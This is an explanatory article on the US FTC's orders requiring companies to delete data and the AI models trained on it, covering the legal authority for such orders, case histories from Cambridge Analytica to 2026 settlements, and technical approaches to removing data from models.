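# Algorithmic disgorgement: the FTC's orders to delete models built on improperly obtained data

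## Where the remedy came from and what legal power supports it

Algorithmic disgorgement is the US Federal Trade Commission's name for an order that makes a company delete data tied to a legal violation and the models or algorithms built from it. The reasoning is that a company that breaks the law to get data should not keep what it made with it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), led by up to five commissioners, enforces consumer protection and competition law in the United States. The country has no comprehensive privacy law, so the agency's privacy cases rely mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.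 The Commission can pursue a violation in its own administrative proceeding, which ends in a cease-and-desist order, or ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b). Most privacy cases end in a consent order, without a trial or ruling. A consent order is binding, but the company agrees to its terms in a settlement, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, but it can for breach of an order. In early 2021, the law firm Perkins Coie put the maximum penalty at more than $43,000 per violation.

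The usual privacy settlement made a company erase the data but left it with the model trained on that data. A machine learning model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors on its training examples. After training, the company no longer needs the examples. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, the most detailed legal critique of these orders, points out that anyone who holds the weights can largely reproduce what the model does without paying to train it again. A company can therefore erase every photograph it obtained unlawfully and still use, license or sell the face recognition system it trained on them. It can also use that system to help train a new one.

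Deleting the data does not fully protect the people in it. Models sometimes store passages of their training data nearly word for word, and Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT. Even a model that has memorised nothing can infer someone's health or politics from patterns in other people's records.

### Cambridge Analytica

The first final order of this kind, dated 25 November 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consulting company that sold voter profiling and targeted marketing. According to Commissioner Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the company learned around the start of 2014 of University of Cambridge research which found that a person's public "likes" on Facebook predict scores on five personality traits, including openness and neuroticism. The company wanted such scores for American voters and partnered with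 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychology researcher who already had an app registered with Facebook. The registration mattered because Facebook was about to stop apps from collecting data on their users' friends, but existing apps had another year before the limit applied to them.

Kogan turned his app into a personality survey, the GSRApp, also known as "thisisyourdigitallife". Survey firms recruited Americans to take it for a few dollars each. Participants also let the app collect their Facebook data, and Kogan trained an algorithm on their survey answers and Facebook likes. The trained algorithm needed only likes, so it could also score the participants' friends, who had never taken the survey or used the app. Kogan and the company then matched the scores to voter registration records. Most of the commercial value came from scoring the friends and matching them to voter records, since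 a few hundred thousand survey responses would have been too few to be much use for targeting an electorate.

Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica, its chief executive Alexander Nix and Kogan then assured participants, when asking for their consent, that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But it collected each user's Facebook ID, a permanent identifier that leads to the person's profile. According to Phillips, the app gathered data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. When the press reported on the project in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the data be deleted. Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had deleted it, but in 2019 the Commission found that other people or companies still held the data, models based on it, or both.

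The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to destroy everything it had collected through the app, and any work product that came from it "in whole or in part", including "any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do so, with an exception for material that a government agency, such as the UK's data protection regulator, held or needed. It then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and to name everyone it had shared the data with. A separate paragraph permanently barred the company from using, selling or benefiting from the data.

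The order also covered data from the app users' friends, although the deception count concerned only what the app told its own users. The friends saw no promise, and Facebook's rules at the time allowed the app to collect their data. But the app reached them through users whose consent it had obtained by deception, which is a reasonable ground for treating all the data as unlawfully obtained under the complaint's allegations.

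The case is a weak precedent. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. It never answered the complaint or opposed the motion for a decision, so the Commission could take the alleged facts as true under its own rules. The company did not consent to the order, although Wilf-Townsend calls it a consent order. Nix and Kogan did settle, on terms that also included destroying algorithms. Nobody argued that the deletion clause went too far, and a defunct firm had no reason to. Phillips's opinion describes the clause in one sentence and does not separately justify it. The FTC's press release, which reported a 5–0 vote, mentioned the deletion of personal information but not of algorithms.

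### The commissioners' case for it

Two commissioners who had voted for the 2019 order argued for the remedy later, when the FTC settled with Everalbum in January 2021. Everalbum, a photo app company, had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra wrote that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called this "an important course correction".

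Chopra was referring to the Commission's treatment of much larger companies. In July 2019 it had settled with Facebook over violations of an earlier order, including unlawful face recognition practices. Facebook paid $5 billion and kept its face recognition technology. On the same day, the Commission accepted settlements that called for two individuals, Nix and Kogan, to destroy algorithms. Two months later it settled with Google and YouTube over the collection of children's data without parental consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Chopra dissented in both cases, and both votes were 3–2. He objected to the YouTube settlement partly because, he argued, the fine did nothing to reverse the added value of a prediction algorithm trained on that data. His comparison is fair, and awkward for the agency, because the two companies that kept their algorithms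 probably had the most valuable ones.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter in both cases, became the remedy's main advocate. In February 2021, as acting chair, she gave a speech that Columbia Law School's blog published as *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*. When consumers pay for a deceptively marketed product, the FTC routinely makes the seller disgorge (give up) the money. She argued that in privacy cases, where consumers often hand over data instead of money and the company uses it to build an algorithm, the violator should give up the algorithm. That spring, in her introduction to the agency's yearly highlights, she called the Everalbum term a "novel algorithmic disgorgement remedy". The word "disgorgement" does not appear in the 2019 opinion or order. President Trump removed Slaughter from the Commission in March 2025, and her challenge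 reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*.

She also wanted the remedy to deter future violations. The first question in the speech was whether the FTC was doing all it could to prevent them, by the company in the case and by others in the market. In an interview for Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* (2021), she spoke of getting at the incentives that lead companies to collect data unlawfully, and said the Cambridge Analytica order "lays the groundwork" for doing so. *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, her 2021 Yale Journal of Law and Technology article with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal, tells companies more bluntly that collecting data illicitly to train AI models is "Not worth it."

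Slaughter does not separate disgorgement from deterrence. Disgorgement returns a wrongdoer to where it would have been without the wrong, so it can take no more than the gain. A remedy meant to deter isn't limited in this way, and if companies expect to escape most of the time, it has to take away more than they gained to change their behaviour. When a company has built its whole model from improperly obtained data, deletion serves both purposes about equally well. The difference matters when a court asks what kind of power the FTC is using.

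### Whether the FTC has the power

No statute mentions model deletion in connection with the FTC. Slaughter's article traces the authority to the agency's general power to grant relief that is "reasonably tailored" to the violation. Later writers have relied on that statement, including Goland (2024), who quotes it in *Algorithmic Disgorgement* when describing the agency's authority. But it is one commissioner's reading, published in a law journal. Wilf-Townsend, citing Goland, explains that the FTC had never had to name a specific source of power for the remedy because no company had challenged it.

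Case law supports this reading. Since *Jacob Siegel v. FTC* in 1946, courts have left the choice of remedy largely to the Commission, so long as the remedy bears a reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. Slaughter's footnote cites *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), where the Supreme Court said the agency need not confine an order to the "narrow lane" of past violations and may close "all roads to the prohibited goal". The Cambridge Analytica opinion relies on the same line of cases, under which the Commission can order a company that lied about one product to stop lying about all of them.

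An order to delete a model easily meets the test in a case like Cambridge Analytica. The company obtained consent by making a false statement, collected data through that consent and obtained an algorithm trained on the data. If it could keep the algorithm, it would go on benefiting from the false statement for as long as the algorithm worked. The relation between violation and remedy weakens as the improperly obtained share of the training data shrinks, but the orders' "in whole or in part" wording makes no allowance for that.

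A harder problem is that none of the precedents approved destroying something the company had already built. They concern how widely the Commission may forbid future conduct, which was pricing in *Ruberoid* and advertising in the later cases. Section 5 lets the Commission order a company to "cease and desist", and a company could argue that it does so when it stops using the model. The Copyright Act expressly lets courts order the destruction of articles that can be used to make infringing copies, but the FTC Act has no such clause.

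The best justification for ordering deletion is that it makes a ban on using the model enforceable. Such a ban is plainly within the agency's power, but it is hard to police while the model exists, because a company can copy a file in minutes and run it where no regulator will look. The certificates that Facebook collected after 2015 show how unreliable a bare assurance is here, although a deletion order also ultimately depends on a sworn statement.

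For over four decades, the FTC used Section 13(b) to obtain money in federal court, either to refund consumers or to strip wrongdoers of their profits (Cooper and Kobayashi, 2023). On 22 April 2021, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section does not allow this, because it authorises a "permanent injunction", not an award of money. Slaughter said the Court had ruled for "scam artists and dishonest corporations". The think tank TechFreedom disagreed in its *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021), arguing that the justices had simply read the statute as written and that other sections still let the FTC recover money.

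The *AMG* ruling came ten weeks after the speech in which Slaughter justified model deletion by analogy with monetary disgorgement. If deletion is a form of disgorgement, *AMG* looks like a serious threat to it, at least in federal court.

Wilf-Townsend replies that model deletion is a forward-looking, non-monetary remedy, since it transfers no money and works by preventing future use of the model. The Court took away retrospective monetary relief but said clearly that injunctions of this kind remain available, so he expects the remedy to survive *AMG* intact. In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (Jotwell, 2025), a review of his article, Margot Kaminski notes the irony that the FTC may keep the remedy because "disgorgement" is a misnomer. In Wilf-Townsend's account, the test a court would apply under Section 13(b) is loose and comes close to a policy judgment, because the judge weighs the interests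 on each side and asks what would serve the public.

This reply seems right on the narrow question of *AMG*. The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders also support it, since they came out of the Commission's own administrative process and never depended on Section 13(b). The reply is weaker against the objection that deletion is a punishment. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, noted that the agency had not accused Everalbum of misusing the technology itself, and took Chopra's talk of forfeited fruits to mean that the loss of the algorithms was a penalty. That label could matter a great deal, because the FTC cannot obtain penalties for first violations of Section 5.

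The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), which held that disgorgement won by the securities regulator counted as a "penalty" for purposes of the time limit on such claims, partly because its aim was to deter. *Equitable Monetary Relief Under the FTC Act* describes that decision as a driving force behind the challenges to the FTC's own monetary powers. *Kokesh* does not govern model deletion, but a company fighting a deletion order would quote Slaughter's "Not worth it" and Chopra's "forfeit". The FTC would do better to argue that the model must be deleted because its continued use prolongs the violation.

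### A rule that never came, and a theory about motive

In August 2022, the FTC published an early notice of a possible rule on commercial surveillance and data security. It raised the idea of including algorithmic disgorgement in the rule to keep companies from "profiting from unlawful practices" that involve automated systems. This could have given the remedy a firmer legal basis. A rule could not have created a power that the Act withholds, but it would have forced the Commission to set out its legal reasoning and given companies something to contest. The FTC can also seek civil penalties for a first violation of such a rule, which Chopra had complained it could not do with Everalbum. Nothing came of the idea, and Wilf-Townsend (2025) found no regulation, guidance or statute that addresses when model deletion is appropriate.

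Kaminski suggests that legal scholars have missed an institutional explanation for why the FTC took up the remedy. The agency increasingly ordered deletion after it lost its monetary remedies in *AMG* in 2021, and Slaughter and Chopra may have been building a replacement as the Court took other tools away. Gupta (2023), writing about orders that make companies run corrective advertising, likewise saw the ruling as a reason for the FTC to make more use of its non-monetary powers.

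But the dates don't fit this account of the remedy's origin. The Cambridge Analytica order came seventeen months before *AMG*, and the Everalbum settlement three months before. The theory may still be partly right, because the threat was visible early. A federal appeals court had rejected the FTC's reading of Section 13(b) in August 2019, and by the time of Everalbum the Supreme Court was reviewing the question, as Perkins Coie noted in its commentary on the settlement. Chopra was looking for other tools by then; in October 2020 Chopra and Levine had proposed reviving a neglected power to seek penalties. But the FTC had drafted the Cambridge Analytica terms by July 2019, before even the appeals court ruled.

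The first two cases have a simpler explanation, which is that money was a poor remedy in both, however the Supreme Court might rule. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, and Everalbum's app was free, so its users had paid nothing that the FTC could refund. Each company had gained data and the technology it made from that data. Kaminski's theory fits the remedy's growth after 2021 better than its invention, but even there it needs evidence from inside the agency that nobody has yet produced.

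### No ruling from a court

As of 2025, according to Wilf-Townsend, no court had ruled on model deletion in a contested case. Federal judges have signed several of the FTC's orders, but those were settlements that both sides asked them to approve. A judge who approves a settlement does not decide whether the agency could have won the same terms if the company had contested them.

The first substantive ruling on the remedy may come from a case the FTC did not bring. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and private litigants have taken up the remedy. Texas sought it from Meta under the state's biometric privacy law, and the New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. The newspaper relies on the Copyright Act's destruction clause, however, so a win would do little to clarify the FTC's power under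 Section 5. The FTC itself may not press the issue. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, March 2026) reported Commissioner Mark Meador's remark that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

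## What the orders require, case by case

Everalbum's January 2021 settlement became the template for later deletion orders and introduced the term "Affected Work Product" for the models a company must destroy. Unlike Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum was still in business and stood to lose a face recognition product.

### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored and organised people's photos and videos. According to the FTC, in February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which used face recognition to group photos by the people in them, and switched it on by default for all mobile users. From July 2018 to April 2019, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. Only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union had that choice, while everyone else had the feature on and could not turn it off. Everalbum also promised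 to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it kept them all.

Meanwhile, between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with images from public datasets to make four training sets. It used the technology developed from one set in its Friends feature and in the face recognition services it sold to businesses. It never gave those businesses the users' photos.

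The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings, strings of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face, unless the user expressly consented within that time. It also had 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever users, which the order calls Affected Work Product.

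The model clause is much broader than the clauses on photos and embeddings. "Biometric Information" includes ordinary pictures of a face, and the definition has no exception for consent. If a user agreed to face recognition on day 60, Everalbum could keep that user's embedding but still had to delete any model trained on their photos. The clause also covers photos from users who had always had a choice about the feature, and photos that Everalbum used for training before July 2018, when it began making the false statements about face recognition. Because the clause covers models trained even "in part" on users' photos, Everalbum had to delete them however large the share of public images in their training sets. A practical reason for this breadth is that a company can delete one person's embedding and leave the rest alone, but a model's weights mix information from everyone's photos.

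The order has gaps, though. Everalbum could keep using the models until the 90 days ran out, and it did not have to contact business customers who might hold copies. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a new model trained on an old one's outputs, because such a model draws on the Ever photos only indirectly and a court could read "in part using" either way. The company could also still build face recognition from other data.

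Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that a government agency requested or that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. But it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and on what legal ground. Once that ground no longer applied, it had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had deleted the material. The order runs for at least 20 years, during which the FTC can demand further sworn reports and records with ten days' notice.

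### What Paravision reported

The order also required a sworn compliance report after one year. Such reports usually become public only through a freedom of information request, but the FTC promised to publish this one. It made the promise in a letter of 6 May 2021, the day before the order became final, in response to the World Privacy Forum's comment on the settlement. The group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* quotes the letter.

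Everalbum had closed the Ever app in September 2020, and a year later it renamed itself Paravision. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the report on 5 May 2022. In it, Paravision covers the deletion clauses in one sentence, saying that it "timely submitted written statements" to the Commission confirming that it had deleted what the order required. The published file does not include those statements. Its only exhibit is a set of forms in which staff acknowledge receiving a copy of the order.

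Paravision swore that the technology it sells "was not trained on any Covered Information collected through the Ever application". It said its training images came from public datasets, employees who had consented in writing, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts require them to obtain consent.

The report is therefore good evidence that Paravision told the FTC it had complied. It is also some evidence that Paravision did comply, because a false statement would have exposed Aley to prosecution for perjury and the company to civil penalties. But the public cannot learn from the report how many models Paravision destroyed, what it did about backups, or whether it used the old models to sort or label images for the new ones. The report also doesn't mention any outside check. The FTC may know more, from the unpublished statements or from using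 its inspection powers.

The deletion's effect on the company is also unclear. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* noted that, by the time the order became final, Paravision said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. A year later, it described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, a series of benchmarks. If both statements are accurate, the company replaced its models without losing its place in the market, and Chopra's talk of forfeiture overstated the damage.

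### How the later orders differ

| | Everalbum (2021) | WW/Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged violation | Deception about face recognition and about deleting photos | Collecting children's data without proper notice and parental consent, and keeping it too long | Unfair use of face recognition on shoppers, and breach of a 2010 data security order |
| Models covered | Those developed in whole or in part from Ever users' biometric information | Those developed in whole or in part from children's data collected through Kurbo | Those developed from images tied to the face recognition system |
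| Deadlines | 30 days for photos, 90 for embeddings and models | 30 days for data, 90 for models | 45 days for images, 60 to instruct recipients |
| Confirmation | Sworn statement on each deletion | Sworn statement on models | Terms include a yearly certification by the chief executive |
| People to contact | No outside recipients | Parents, if the company wanted to keep a child's data | Third parties that received the images |

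WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight loss app to children as young as eight. The app recorded their food intake, activity and weight. Children under 13 were supposed to sign up through a parent, but the FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged them to claim to be older. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of users who had claimed to be older changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 but kept their access to the app.

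This was the first COPPA case in which the FTC obtained model deletion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The companies also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, which COPPA allows for a first violation. The Justice Department filed the case in federal court for the FTC, and a judge approved the settlement on 3 March 2022.

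*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), by lawyers at Wiley, quotes the deletion terms. If parents later received proper notice and consented, the companies could keep a child's records. As with Everalbum, though, consent could not save the models, because the definition of Affected Work Product covers models built from any child's data collected through Kurbo. The FTC's announcement described the clause more narrowly, as applying to work product that used illegally collected data, but the order's wording binds the companies and contains no such limit.

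Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the companies also had to report how they had notified parents and for how many accounts. The FTC can check the number of accounts against the companies' records, but for the models it received only a sworn statement that they had been deleted.

Everalbum had trained face recognition technology on its users' photos and sold it. The violations the FTC announced against WW and Kurbo concerned sign-up screens, privacy notices and data retention, and none involved building or using a model. If the companies had trained nothing on the children's data, the model clause gave them nothing to delete. The FTC was evidently starting to treat the clause as a standard term in cases of unlawful data collection, whether or not it knew of a model to destroy.

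Two settlements in May 2023 also required companies to delete models. Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, had to delete models built from children's data that it had collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. This definition matched the violation more closely than the Kurbo definition did. The FTC also obtained a $6 million penalty but suspended it because Edmodo could not pay. Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully, and to pay $5.8 million towards refunds. The FTC alleged that Ring had trained algorithms on customers' videos without their consent, so this case resembled Everalbum more closely.

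### Rite Aid

The Rite Aid settlement, announced on 19 December 2023, extended the remedy to a company that the FTC had not accused of obtaining the data unlawfully. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting or other trouble. It worked with two contractors to build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of low quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a shopper to the database, it alerted staff.

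Thousands of the matches were wrong. According to the FTC, the software flagged one person at dozens of shops across the country, and false alerts were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Staff followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. Rite Aid had not asked either supplier of the technology whether anyone had tested its accuracy, and it did not track false matches afterwards. The FTC charged that this use of the technology was unfair.

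Deletion took away Rite Aid's means of continuing a harmful practice, and it came with a five-year ban on face recognition. The usual argument for deletion, that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law, fits this case poorly because Rite Aid did not deceive anyone to get a valuable model. According to Covington's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), if the company later wants to use an automated biometric surveillance system, it must first set up a programme to find and address the risks, including harm that falls more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age.

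The settlement also covered copies held by third parties, which the Everalbum order had not done. The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance* reports that Rite Aid had 60 days to identify everyone who had received its images and tell them to delete the images. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies Deploying Facial Recognition Continue to Be Watched* notes that the instruction also had to cover models that recipients had developed with the images. This matters when a company buys its technology from a supplier, because the supplier may use the company's images to improve software that it sells to others.

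But the order binds Rite Aid, not the recipients, so a supplier with no other part in the case could ignore the letter without breaching the order. And if the supplier had trained its software entirely on pictures from other sources, it had nothing to delete and could keep selling the same product to other shops, however inaccurate it was.

The HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended more than three years earlier. The company had also filed for bankruptcy that October. Like Cambridge Analytica, it had little reason to spend money contesting a deletion clause, so the FTC's broadest use of the remedy was also never tested.

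In February 2024, the FTC applied the remedy to web browsing data. It alleged that the antivirus company Avast had promised to protect users from online tracking while selling their browsing histories through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it.

### The 2026 settlements

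The FTC's more recent orders have been narrower. Its final order against General Motors, the *Decision and Order* of 13 January 2026, concerns location data and records of how people drive. With some exceptions, General Motors has 180 days to delete the data it already holds. The order covers derived data, "including data generated algorithmically", so it applies to records of hard braking that software has inferred from a car's signals. It does not mention models trained on such records.

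The order probably doesn't implicitly cover models, because one of its exceptions lets General Motors keep driver data that it needs to improve or develop products, services or technology, as long as the purpose is not marketing. Presumably, the company can also keep a model it has developed from that data. The order also differs from Rite Aid's in how it treats outside recipients. General Motors must ask the companies it shared data with to delete it, and may not share more with any of them until that company confirms that it received the request. Recipients therefore have a commercial reason to confirm receipt, but not to delete the data.

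Some of this predates the present Commission. The FTC first announced the General Motors settlement in January 2025, in the last days of Lina Khan's time as chair, and Khan had championed the deletion clause in the Kurbo case.

The OkCupid settlement of March 2026 is better evidence of a change. The FTC alleged that the dating service gave an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, in breach of its privacy policy. It also alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match spent years concealing this and tried to obstruct the investigation. The recipient was Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to OkCupid in 2014 that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. Clarifai used the photos to train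 face recognition models.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. It does not require any deletion. There was no fine because the FTC cannot seek penalties for a first violation of Section 5. That limit does not explain the lack of a deletion clause, since Everalbum's settlement of the same kind of deception charge did require deletion.

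A clause copied from the Everalbum order would have achieved little in the OkCupid case, because Clarifai had the models and was not a party. The FTC could instead have followed the Rite Aid order and required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete them. That would have been only a request, and OkCupid may have had no right to insist, because it had handed over the photos without any contractual limit on their use.

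Clarifai nonetheless certified to the FTC on 7 April, eight days after the settlement reached the court, that it had deleted the data, according to a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not passed the data on. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC should never have "settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

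Some websites wrongly reported that the FTC had ordered the deletion. AInauten's *Clarifai deletes 3 million photos that OkCupid provided*, for example, attributes it to "an FTC settlement with Clarifai", but there was no such settlement, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The FTC could have sought penalties if Paravision had kept a model in breach of its order, but Clarifai is under no order. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Public pressure or private contact with the FTC may have led to the deletion, but neither Clarifai nor the FTC has explained why Clarifai acted.

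In May 2026, the FTC filed a proposed settlement with Kochava, a data broker it had sued in 2022 over the use and disclosure of data from people's phones. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) restricts the sale of data that shows people at sensitive locations such as clinics, places of worship and shelters. Unless someone has confirmed that the people in the data consented, Kochava must delete it or make it non-sensitive, normally within 30 days of starting the process. The order's definitions cover location records and personal identifiers and mention neither models nor algorithms. The definitions alone don't settle how far the deletion duties extend, because an order can name algorithms in an operative clause, as Cambridge Analytica's did.

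### Signals from the Commission

When Meador made his remark about "extreme" measures in March 2026, he and Chairman Andrew Ferguson were the Commission's only members, so his view matters more than one commissioner's usually would. Hughes and Whitford, reporting for the news service MLex, took the remark as a sign that the agency could be moving away from deletion. Law360, another legal news service, interpreted it differently. The remark fits either a retreat from deletion or a decision to save it for the worst cases. The OkCupid settlement later that month makes a retreat somewhat more likely, because the FTC did not ask for deletion even though it had alleged a large disclosure and years of concealment.

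Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave a more general reason for restraint in a speech on 12 March. Mufarrige (2026) argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, and that people may not choose products on that basis as they do on price. A company's statements about privacy may then be less likely to be "material", as Section 5 requires for deception. If the agency applied this strictly, it would bring fewer cases like Everalbum's, whatever it thought of deletion. But Mufarrige was speaking personally, and less than three weeks later the bureau brought the OkCupid case, which rested entirely on broken privacy promises.

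The Commission has also undone an earlier order to avoid burdening AI companies. In December 2025, it cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in setting aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The order had barred Rytr from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, which the agency had said could flood the market with fakes. The case did not involve unlawfully obtained data or model deletion, so it is only indirect evidence about the remedy. But a company still bound by a deletion order could now cite Rytr in asking the Commission to reopen that order.

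## Whether data can be removed from a trained model

A company cannot erase one user's data from a trained model and leave the rest unchanged, as it can with a row in a database, because training spreads the influence of each example over weights that all the examples share.

Training software works through the examples in small batches. After each batch, it calculates how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. A single photo can therefore move millions of weights by tiny amounts. The next batch starts from the shifted weights, so its adjustments differ slightly from what they would have been without the photo, and the difference carries through to the end of training. Even if a company had recorded the photo's first adjustment, subtracting it would not remove the photo's full effect, because later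 adjustments depend on it.

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), a paper by four Amazon researchers, separates structural methods of removal from empirical ones. With a structural method, the company trains the model in a way that guarantees the deleted data has no influence on what remains. With an empirical method, the company alters the finished model and then has to measure how much of the data's influence is left. The paper uses "model disgorgement" to mean removing the data's effects from a model that the company keeps, whereas the FTC's term means giving up the model.

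### Destroying the model or retraining it

Destroying the model is the most certain way to remove the data's influence. Once every copy is gone, nobody has to work out how the data affected the weights. But the company also loses whatever the model learned from data it was entitled to use.

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is nearly as certain, since data that was absent from training cannot have influenced the new model, but it is only as reliable as the company's list of what to leave out. Achille and colleagues consider retraining a model with hundreds of billions of weights after each request unviable, and add that the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt software built around the old one. Liu, Yao and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) that retraining also requires access to the whole training set.

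The cost objection depends on a company receiving a stream of individual requests, such as those people can make under European data protection law. A single FTC order covers everyone in the affected group, so the company retrains only once, which a company of Everalbum's size may well be able to afford. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, in three days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips. Face recognition models are usually much smaller.

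A model retrained without the deleted data may still produce outputs that resemble it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because the pictures include people's own photos from places like Disney World. An output that resembles deleted data is therefore weak evidence that a company has kept a model it was ordered to delete.

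### Training in separate parts

A company can design training so that removing data later takes less computation. In the best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the company divides the data into parts, trains a separate sub-model on each part and combines the sub-models' predictions. To remove a record, it drops or retrains only the sub-model that used it. Achille and colleagues say this leaves "strictly zero influence" from the deleted data.

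Suppose a company splits its data into twenty equal parts, keeps each user's data in one part, and trains a separate sub-model on each part. Removing one user means retraining one sub-model, which is about 5% of the original work. If the company has to remove 30 users spread at random, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. It should expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) ≈ 15.7 sub-models, which is nearly 80% of the original work. For 100 users, it should expect to retrain 19.9. If the company had instead grouped its data by source and consent, the same 30 users could all be in one part, and it could drop that part and its sub-model without retraining anything.

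The FTC's orders cover a whole class of users, such as everyone whose face Everalbum took from the Ever app, so if the training data were split at random, almost every part would contain affected data and need retraining. Splitting by source could save most of the model, but only if the company had separated the same data that a regulator later ordered it to remove. Everalbum had combined users' faces with public images in its training sets. Kurbo would have had a harder problem, because hundreds of children had first signed up as older users, and splitting by stated age would have put their data in with the adults'.

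Grouping training data by source can also reduce accuracy. A sub-model trained on only one kind of data becomes too specialized, and Achille and colleagues warn that a combination of several such models could perform much worse than one model trained on everything. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls SISA-style training "rarely practical for modern LLMs" (large language models) because it needs special training software and much more storage. A company also can't convert an existing model to this design.

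FlexOlmo suggests that the survey is too pessimistic about splitting by source. Its developers, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, started with a model trained on public web text. They kept that model fixed and trained a separate module on each of several other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. Anyone running the combined model can exclude a collection by leaving out its module, without retraining. When the developers left out the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

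A version with four data sources averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional model trained on all the sources together scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with the same amount of data, which took twice the computing power. Separation therefore lowered the score by a few points at most. The 47.8 depends on an optional tuning step, without which the score was 46.7. For that step, software chose public documents that resembled the separate collections, which could leave a faint trace of a collection after its module is removed.

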